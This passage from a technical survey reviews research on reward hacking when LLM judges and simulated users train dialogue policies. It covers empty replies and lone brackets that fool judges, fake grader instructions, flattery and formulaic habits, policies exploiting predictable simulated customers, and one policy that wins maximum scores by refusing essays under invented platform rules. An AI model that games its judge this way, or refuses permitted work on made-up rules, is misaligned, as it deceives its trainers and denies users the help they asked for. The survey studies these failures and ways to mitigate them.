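The resulting evaluator, MTDEval, roughly matched much larger judges at choosing the dialogue that people preferred, but it was less consistent at giving ratings. The first three rows below show the percentage of correct choices, excluding ties, and the last two show correlations with human ratings.

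| Test | MTDEval | Best of four large judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, choices | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| Daily-MTD, choices | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| xDial-IEval, choices | 86.1 | 90.1 |
| Daily-MTD, ratings | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| MT-Bench, ratings | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The main benefit was lower cost, since one small model replaced five large ones. The small model scores whole dialogues, so these results don't show whether it could score single turns.

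The calculation with three judges assumes that their errors are independent, which is often false. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times and found that its errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and above 0.94 for Qwen3 judges. If three votes are each right 80% of the time, a majority is right 89.6% of the time when the errors are independent, but only about 80.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.7, according to the team's formula. Mixing judges from different companies also helped less than independence would predict. Voting can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and a test like *MICA*'s, which replaced one judge with another, would not detect it.

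Better training may improve a judge's accuracy more than extra votes. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a judge's verdict on a subjective task depends heavily on the criteria it uses. Developers usually train judges with a single reward for the final verdict, which gives every word of the judge's reasoning the same credit, much as an outcome reward gives every turn in a dialogue the same credit. Training judges instead on people's written reasons for their preferences improved accuracy on subjective tasks by 2 to 9 percentage points.

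### Rankings of models and scores for turns

*EIBench* offers a rare comparison between people and simulators that score every turn. Zhu and colleagues ranked 15 models with Qwen3-Max as the simulator and again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also collected more than 4,000 annotations from people who talked to two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better.

Leaving out each simulator's ranking of its own model, the two simulators had a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation with people was 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two small Qwen models came last in all three rankings, and without them the correlations with people fall to about 0.7 and 0.5. The table shows the simulators' own models and four others that people ranked differently from both simulators:

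| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Each simulator clearly favoured its own model. From a sample of dialogues, the team concluded that people cared more than the simulators did about how the assistant positioned itself. The Gemini models often put themselves on the user's side with phrases like "let's figure this out together", while Claude sounded more like an outside helper. Kimi sometimes included its inner monologue in a reply, which several annotators found unnatural, and the simulators gave this less weight too. The two simulators also agreed with each other more than with people, as they would if they shared biases.

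A judge can rank models perfectly even if its scores for single turns are inaccurate, because the ranking averages over many turns. *EIBench* has 213 test scenarios with up to eight replies each, or up to about 1,700 replies per model. Suppose the random error in each turn score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one model's replies are better by 0.03 on average. The standard error of the difference between the two models' averages is then only about 0.007, so the judge will almost certainly rank them correctly. But if a trainer compares one reply from each model and the true difference is 0.03, the judge will prefer the better reply only 54% of the time.

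Some biases also cancel out when a judge ranks models, but not in training. If every model writes long replies equally often, a bonus for length raises all their average scores by the same amount. In training, the same bonus still favours the longer replies within a group of rollouts from one policy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's turn-by-turn updates are noisy, and their human annotators chose between models without rating individual replies.

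## How do policies come to exploit a judge?

A flaw in a judge affects training only if the policy writes the kind of reply that triggers it. A judge might accept any answer that consists of a single bracket, but this would do no harm if the policy never wrote one. A list of a judge's static biases, such as preferences for length or flattery, therefore doesn't show which ones a policy will exploit.

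Most controlled studies of how policies exploit a judge use single replies, often in mathematics, where a program can detect the judge's errors. Their results may not carry over to long conversations, though one paper gives some reason to think they will. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy trained over several turns with a simulated user exploited its reward model partly through the same habits as in single-turn training.

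### Empty answers that pass as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in their judge when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was right. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking these responses correct.

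The team then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on one set of general questions. These are false-positive rates because none of the responses contained an answer.

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
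| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

LLaMA3-70B accepted a response that was just a comma 79.7% of the time. Using a larger judge did not prevent such errors, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty responses more than five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter one.

To repair the flaw, the team had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it wrong, and added it to 160,000 existing training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this data accepted none of the ten responses on the general questions. But a judge trained on only the original 160,000 examples already accepted them at most 0.5% of the time, so a harder set of questions measures the repair better. On that set, the false-positive rate for "Thought process:" was 10.9% without the extra examples and 2.0%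 with them. The new judge still agreed closely with human graders.

Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's instructions did help, because the judge then had little to do except compare the response with the correct answer. Most conversations have no correct answer, so this remedy isn't available for them.

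### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit. Their prediction rests on a pattern's exposure, the number of times per training step that the policy can expect to earn a reward with it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards it, $N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses that contain the pattern before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them consist of an empty opening, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. If the judge accepts a second pattern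 90% of the time but only 0.5% of responses contain it, its exposure is about 1.2. The policy will therefore probably exploit the first pattern, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

The researchers tested 14 patterns, including a lone bracket, a bare claim that the answer is correct, and fake instructions to the grader. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on math problems for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as its only reward. A separate program checked the answers without affecting training. The untrained model produced one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too rarely for training to make any of them common. So before this training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct answers, with each pattern replacing between 0.3% and 4% of them. Changing these shares between runs varied how often the policy used a pattern while the judge stayed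 the same.

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and in 5 it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. The policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. In six further runs, the team included only two patterns, chosen so that the one with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two components, false-positive rate or frequency. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six.

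Auditing the judge alone is still fairly informative. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 core runs, the judge's false-positive rate is higher for the exploited pattern 94% of the time. Exposure, which also takes the policy into account, is higher for the exploited pattern 97% of the time. Measuring the policy helps most in predicting which flaw it will find first.

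A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether a policy would exploit it. One judge was a version of another that its developers had trained further to check mathematics. It was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted a lone bracket as the answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. Ordinary answers almost never consist of a lone bracket, so a test on ordinary answers can't detect this flaw.

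Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. GRPO's normalisation may explain this difference. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses in a group, that response gets an advantage of +2.47. If it accepts five, each gets +0.72. Honest attempts at a hard problem usually fail, so an exploit may be the only response in its group that the judge accepts. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which could account for part of the difference. If the explanation is right, a dialogue policy should be most likely to exploit its judge in conversations it cannot yet handle, such as when a shop has to refuse a customer's request.

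The audit needs only 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of what one training run generates, to measure how often the policy uses each pattern. Acting on the result is harder. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. Replacing the judge was more effective. xVerify, a small model built to check answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Among general models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

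These experiments produced exploitation only when the patterns were added to the fine-tuning data. Three runs without them showed none, and in the main runs they made up about a quarter of the examples. In conversation, a policy may not need added patterns, because compliments, reassurance and long replies are common from the start. But the judge's flaw is of a different kind there. Judges accept or reject an answer to a mathematics problem, whereas a compliment may only raise a reply's score a little.

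### A known bias added to a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of flaw by deliberately adding a bias to the reward. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a response for quality and a second checks it for a particular habit. The policy's reward is the quality score plus 0.5 if the response shows the habit. Because the two scores are recorded separately, the team can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus with lower-quality responses.

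The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on single replies to either general instructions or health questions. The team tested four habits on each task: using certain words, adding a blessing, praising its own answer, and following a fixed format. Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking. The team counted hacking as starting at the step where the bonus had clearly made the total reward diverge from the quality score and the habit had become common among high-scoring responses. The last column of the table shows results on a separate benchmark for each task.

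| Task | Rewarded habit | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | | | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | | | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
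| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. On the instruction task, each of the three biases left the policy below its starting score. On the health task, only self-praise did, though the other two biases cancelled most of the benefit of training.

The team uses an odds ratio to explain why the policy found some biases early. The ratio compares how often a habit appears in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10% of good responses and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.20, and their ratio is 0.54. When the ratio is near or above 1, the habit is about as common in good responses as in bad ones, or more common, so training that reinforces good responses can also spread the habit. A habit with a low ratio appears mostly in responses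 that training discourages.

The pattern is clear but rests on six runs, and some habits may have been more common than others at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two other combinations, blessings in the instruction task and a fixed format in the health task, produced no hacking because these habits were too rare. The exposure formula would predict something close to this. If the odds-ratio account also holds in dialogue, policies should find a judge's preference for warmth early, since good support replies are often warm.

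A judge's bias can be just as harmful when the policy finds it late. In both tasks, self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear and did the most damage. A developer who tested the judge in a 250-step run would have missed it.

Habits that were harder to produce spread more slowly after onset. When the team asked the untrained model for each habit, it produced certain words every time but the fixed format in only 66% of attempts. During training, the format spread much more slowly than the other habits at bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

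The team built an agent that searches the training log for signs of hacking, for use when a trainer doesn't have access to the clean score. It compares early and late responses, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at different steps and narrows down when it began. Its best version found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average, but by 82 in the format run, where the hacking spread slowly. Two simpler monitors that read steps in isolation detected hacking in only three of the six runs. A trainer could respond to a detection by returning to an earlier version of the policy, but the agent doesn't repair the judge, and the team tested it only on runs with a single added bias.

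### Judges that reason before scoring

A policy may learn to exploit a stronger judge as well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score directly. The standard was a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores and then served as judges in training. The policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered general requests in a single reply. After training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies.

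Most policies trained with judges that scored directly eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b for each request didn't prevent the collapse.

Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test could not have predicted this. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly had an agreement of 87.8 out of 100, higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 85.9, but only the reasoning judge produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Policies collapsed like the others when their reasoning judges had learned only from gpt-oss-120b's scores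 and not from its written reasoning.

Reasoning judges trained better policies by the experiment's standard, but the responses themselves suggested otherwise. When asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to become successful, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy refused, saying that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It then announced the end of its response, added a note that the refusal had been correct, and invented a set of rules that banned exactly this request. gpt-oss-120b gave the response a 9. The team inspected more than 100 of the policy's responses, and all of them used this strategy.

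The strategy also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%. The team rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to describe this exact trick, but the model still failed to detect it. A policy can therefore learn to mislead judges many times its size, and a second judge may not catch it.

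Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggests that the policies found the strategy only after long exploration. Many of the dialogue experiments are much shorter. *EIBench* trained for 250 steps, for example, so the absence of such tricks there doesn't show that its simulator is robust to them. However, a simulated customer who is refused help for no reason would probably complain in the next message, whereas a judge that scores a single reply has no customer reaction to take into account.

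### Keeping the policy where the judge is reliable

Trainers can also leave the judge alone and restrict how the policy changes. The usual method subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward from the judge, training maximises

$$J(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A judge is likely to be more reliable on ordinary responses than on the strange ones that a policy may discover later. But the penalty applies to every change, so it also slows improvement.

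Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising steepness instead:

$$J(\theta) - c\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The second term is large when a small change in the policy would change the judge's average score a lot, and $c$ sets its weight. The argument for this penalty is that real quality seldom differs much between two nearly identical responses. If a judge gives an answer 5 points with an extra bracket and 1 point without it, at least one of those scores must be wrong. Sharp peaks in the reward are therefore often errors, and the penalty steers training towards flat regions where similar responses get similar scores. The proof assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

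In one experiment, policies were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge had the right answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems these policies solved, along with the results of training with a rule that checks the answer.

| Training | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule |
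|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 52.1 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| Drift penalty | 24.2 | 44.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Steepness penalty | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the policies filled their responses with brackets and formatting tags that disrupted the judge's scoring, and the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The steepness penalty prevented this and beat the drift penalty by 12 to 17 points. Even with the steepness penalty, a rule still beat the judge by 8 points for the larger policy and 15 for the smaller. The penalty adds only modest computation, because generating responses takes far longer than updating the policy.

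The evidence on the drift penalty is mixed. It worked for the larger policy in this experiment, but Liu and colleagues found that it did not stop policies from exploiting judges that score directly. Their policies were larger than the ones in this experiment and were trained on open-ended requests, where a policy can raise its score in many more ways.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could fail, or even encourage hacking, if a judge is wrong across a flat region. They did not observe such a case, but their main tests used mathematics and short written tasks. A dialogue judge's bias toward flattery might be this kind of error, because it raises the scores of many differently worded replies by a similar amount, leaving no sharp peak to penalize.

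### Does scoring every turn multiply exploitation?

A policy scored on each of eight turns has eight chances per conversation to fool the judge, compared with one if only the outcome is scored. The earlier example had 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. With 256 conversations of eight turns each, the judge would score 2,048 replies, and the number of rewarded exploits would rise to 24.6 per step.

That comparison makes dense rewards look worse than they are. Honest replies also earn eight times as many rewards, so the exploit gains no advantage over them. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern became established after it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. If dialogue works the same way, scoring every turn should make exploitation start sooner. Whether it eventually leads to more exploitation probably depends more on how the trainer combines the scores.

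With the earlier judge that adds 0.1 for a compliment, a policy that compliments the customer in all eight turns gains 0.8 if the trainer adds up the scores, and it can gain more by prolonging the conversation. If the trainer averages the scores, the gain is 0.1 however long the conversation lasts. If the judge only divides a fixed outcome score among the turns, as in the ITPO comparison, compliments can't raise the total. This limit only helps if the outcome score is sound, since a policy that fools the final judge raises the total being divided.

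Scoring every reply can make cheating harder. If every reply has to pass and the judge independently passes each bad reply 60% of the time, eight bad replies all pass with probability $0.6^8$, or 1.7%. In practice, a trick that works on the judge once will probably work again, so the real figure would be higher.

All this is inference for dialogue. In mathematics, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how different ways of combining step scores affect exploitation. A reward model scored each step of a solution, and the paper compared the usual sum of later scores with a rule based on the worst step. Under this rule, the worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. If a judge scores the four turns of the lamp conversation at 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the first two turns get 0.1 and the last two get 0, so extra praise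 in a good turn adds no reward.

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The policy had learned to write steps that planned a solution, which scored well, and to avoid the steps that solved the problem, where it might make a mistake. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable much longer, and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3. Hacking still began at step 270, when the policy started to answer with "Thank you" or nothing. The reward model scored each step without access to later ones, so its scores didn't reflect whether a solution followed.

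Adding a reward for reaching the correct answer on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 with the worst-step rule, but did not prevent the summed version from collapsing. However, the worst-step rule would suit dialogue poorly because it gives no credit for correcting a mistake, such as taking back the false statement about damaged goods.

Policies can also exploit averaged step scores. In the mathematics experiments of *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy whose reward combined a final verdict with the average step score padded its solutions with extra steps. When the method instead divided the step rewards by the number of steps, without a further penalty, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. With outcome-only rewards, the policy attached the solution of an easier, already solved problem to its failed attempt, and the judge gave the whole response full marks.

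The closest thing to a direct test over many turns is a video-editing study. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools over dozens of turns, without a user. An outcome reward scored the finished edit using automatic checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro or both, depending on the task. Two of the methods also scored each turn, using a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. One kept the weight of these scores at 0.5 throughout the 50 updates, and the other reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30. Fine Cut, the longest of the four tasks, covers sound and transitions.

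| Training | Score, all tasks | Score, Fine Cut | Tool calls | Cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

The turn judge rewarded careful behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on mistakes, which helped at first. But with a fixed weight on the turn scores, the agent later inspected and reflected so much that it often ran out of turns or time before delivering an edit. After update 30, its turn scores kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The method compared each turn with the same turn number in other rollouts instead of adding scores across turns, so a policy can exploit turn scores even when they aren't summed.

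On Fine Cut, even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training, which is why a trainer might accept the risk. Good and bad turns were more evenly mixed here than in the other tasks, so outcome-only training probably lost the most information by giving every turn the same credit. However, Fine Cut has no automatic check, and the model that graded the test had also supplied the outcome reward.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scoring every turn, because it added a second judge at the same time. A cleaner test would compare three uses of the same judge: scoring once at the end, scoring every turn, and dividing a fixed outcome reward among the turns. People or a program would measure quality separately. *MICA* compared the first two with a single judge, and scoring every turn did better, but its main test used the same three dimensions as the reward.

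Gradually phasing out turn scores is an easy precaution in dialogue training, especially if the policy needs turn-level feedback at the start. After that, only the outcome reward remains. In a support chat where a database check determines the outcome, that reward would be hard to fake. But if a judge also scores the outcome, the policy can learn to exploit that judge's flaws during the remaining updates.

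## Do rising judge scores mean better conversations?

Judge scores can rise in the same way whether the policy is improving or exploiting a flaw in the judge. To tell which is happening, a trainer needs a measurement not used in training, such as a separate benchmark or the opinions of people who talked to the model. In dialogue studies that took such measurements, some gains held up, some shrank and some became losses.

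### A counselling model that learned to say "Okay"

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* gives the most detailed case. A 35-billion-parameter policy read part of a conversation between a clinical counsellor and a patient, then wrote the counsellor's next reply. Its only reward was a score from a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The team also tested the policy regularly on MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients. A language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

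The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 training steps. The MindEval score rose to 3.69, then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. About half of the decline came from the criterion for avoiding repeated phrases and formulaic structure. The clinical accuracy score fell by only 0.12, so as measured by MindEval, the policy mainly became more formulaic.

By the end of training, about 60% of replies started with "Okay", up from almost none. One such reply does no harm, but a reward model that scores each reply separately can't detect that the same opening appears in hundreds of other conversations. The policy also asked several questions at once and restated the patient's words at length. When one patient said that prayer was all they could do about their stress, the policy listed the patient's worries and asked whether they wanted to talk about something else or "just keep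 going with this".

A second policy was trained with a reward model of readers' preferences to write short stories. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The team's remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies, each marked as scoring above or below its group's average. It looks for bad habits in the high-scoring replies and can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

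$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,n,$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of penalties that apply. A reply that scores 1.8 but triggers two penalties drops to 0.8, so it loses to a plainer reply that scores 1.2. The trainer removes a penalty once no reply in a step triggers it.

| Task and reward | Benchmark, peak | Benchmark, end | Reward-model score, end |
|---|---|---|---|
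| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the lower reward-model score did better on the benchmark. The penalties reduced the bad habits but did not eliminate them. The final counselling replies showed, on average, fewer than two of the 20 listed habits with penalties and more than four without. The method also reacts late. The word "okay" spread just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty covered it.

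GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations, so the policy might have learned to suit GLM 5.2's preferences. Two other models rated the same conversations and put the final advantage of the penalties at 0.46 and 0.64, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come from preferences unique to GLM 5.2, but language models may share preferences. About half of the advantage came from the criterion for formulaic writing, which the penalties target directly.

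The study includes no psychologists' ratings of the final conversations. It treats MindEval as the better guide to quality when MindEval and the reward model disagree, although only the reward model learned from psychologists. That is surely right for the "Okay" habit, but it is less clear for some other penalties, such as the one for explaining why an exercise works, since some psychologists might consider that good practice.

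### When the policy continues its own conversations

In that experiment, the policy wrote one reply to a conversation from the dataset and did not continue the conversation. The team suspected that longer rollouts might expose the repetition, because the reward model's input would include the policy's earlier replies. In a second experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and training gave all replies in a conversation the same advantage, based on their average score.

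The outcome was much the same. The reward model's score kept rising, while the MindEval score rose and then fell. With penalties, the MindEval score stayed high. Some of the 13 habits GLM 5.2 found were familiar, such as stacked questions and either-or questions. Others suited a longer exchange, such as retelling what the patient had said or ending with a routine "anything else?" So averaging the scores over a conversation did not protect the policy from a flawed judge.

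The team also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies to the original 30,000 training examples. Each pair contained a good reply and one that triggered a penalty. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy exploited the repaired model too, mostly through different habits, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." The one-word endings may have been an overcorrection, since many of the added pairs had a long-winded reply labeled as the worse one.

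### Judge scores and what people say

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line in everyday conversations between two people. In one method, a judge compared the model's line with the real one and awarded up to 1 point each for similar meaning and for including the same information. The other method directly raised the probability of the real line. They tried each method with and without letting the model reason first.

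Two annotators then compared each model's lines with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate line.

| Training | Log-probability of real lines | Win rate against real lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

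The judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, so the highest-scoring model was the worst at predicting what people said. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, the typical probability of each token in a real line was about 1 in 35 under the untrained model and about 1 in 27,000 under the judge-trained model with reasoning.

Those probabilities alone would be weak evidence against the judge, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on high-scoring replies and makes most other wording less likely. The human comparison is more direct evidence, since the judge-trained models won none of their comparisons while the untrained model won more than a third.

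The judge-trained models learned several habits:

- writing very long replies
- reaffirming details of the conversation for no reason
- asking unnecessary clarifying questions
- putting several alternative replies in brackets
- repeating recent lines word for word

The team filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but others appeared. The unnecessary questions suggest that when trainers use a judge to encourage clarifying questions, the policy may learn to ask them even when they aren't needed.

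The judge was only as large as the policy, and the evidence for its accuracy was indirect. Claude Opus 4.5's scores had correlations above 0.5 with human ratings on the two criteria, and the smaller judge's scores had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's. If both correlations were exactly 0.5, the correlation between the smaller judge's scores and human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The tricks worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use in training.

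Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had more success with a judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write what a particular user might say next. A 397-billion-parameter judge read the user's history and two messages, one real and one generated, and rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be real. A 7 meant that the generated message seemed much more human than the real one. In early experiments, the model had reached such scores through reward hacking, so the team gave no extra reward for scores above 5. They also penalised messages whose length differed too much from that of the real one.

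In a test with 360 people, participants mistook the judge-trained model's message for the real one in 57% of chat comparisons, compared with 49% for a model trained only by imitation. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. Training on a judge's scores can therefore produce a gain that people notice. The large judge, the cap and the length penalty may all have helped, but the study doesn't separate their effects. A perfect imitation should be chosen only half the time, so the 57% may mean that the model learned to exaggerate what people expect a human to sound like.

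### Exploiting the simulated user

A policy can also raise its reward by exploiting the simulated user, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the simulated customer in the lamp conversation always mentions the Saturday deadline when asked, "Is there anything else I should know?" The policy learns to ask this every time and books the right delivery, so the database check correctly passes the order. A real customer might answer "no" and receive the lamp on Monday.

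Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *LOGIGEN*, using a 32-billion-parameter agent that served simulated customers with tools. Its reward came from comparing the final database with the correct one, so it could not earn reward by misleading a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at one of two temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0.1 it nearly always uses its most likely phrasing, while at 1.0 its phrasing varies much more.

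The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than the agent trained with the higher-temperature customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. Its score did not fall with DeepSeek-V3.2, the customer simulator used in training, so testing only with that simulator would not have revealed the problem. With GPT-4.1, the higher-temperature agent remained stable or improved, and eventually scored higher than the first agent.

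Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent learned to exploit predictable phrasing, for instance by asking for things in ways that drew out extra hints. Another possibility is that it had practised with only one style of customer. That would explain a lower score with GPT-4.1, but would less easily explain a score that rises for 600 steps and then falls. In either case, making the customer more varied helped, and a more accurate judge would not have.

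Using a larger model as the customer isn't a reliable fix either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter model as the user and another with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points with the smaller simulator and 8.8 with the larger one. The team ran each version once and warns against treating these leads as stable.

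The best assistants do not make the most realistic simulated users. *OdysSim* (2026) compared simulated customers with people doing the same tasks and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest at behaving like real customers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to simulate people came much closer and nearly matched real users in how it reacted to the agent. Phan and colleagues tested their agents with nine simulated users, which should reveal agent habits that work on only one of them. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their agents' gains carry over to people.

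### Trials with real users

A trial with real users can show whether gains hold outside the simulation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) ran one for an assistant that asks questions before it requests an image. For training, they took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. The assistant saw the shortened request and could question a simulated user who knew the full description. It then wrote a final description, and a judge checked which of the missing details it included. The assistant received one reward per conversation, equal to the share of missing details it recovered, so recovering six out of eight earned 0.75.

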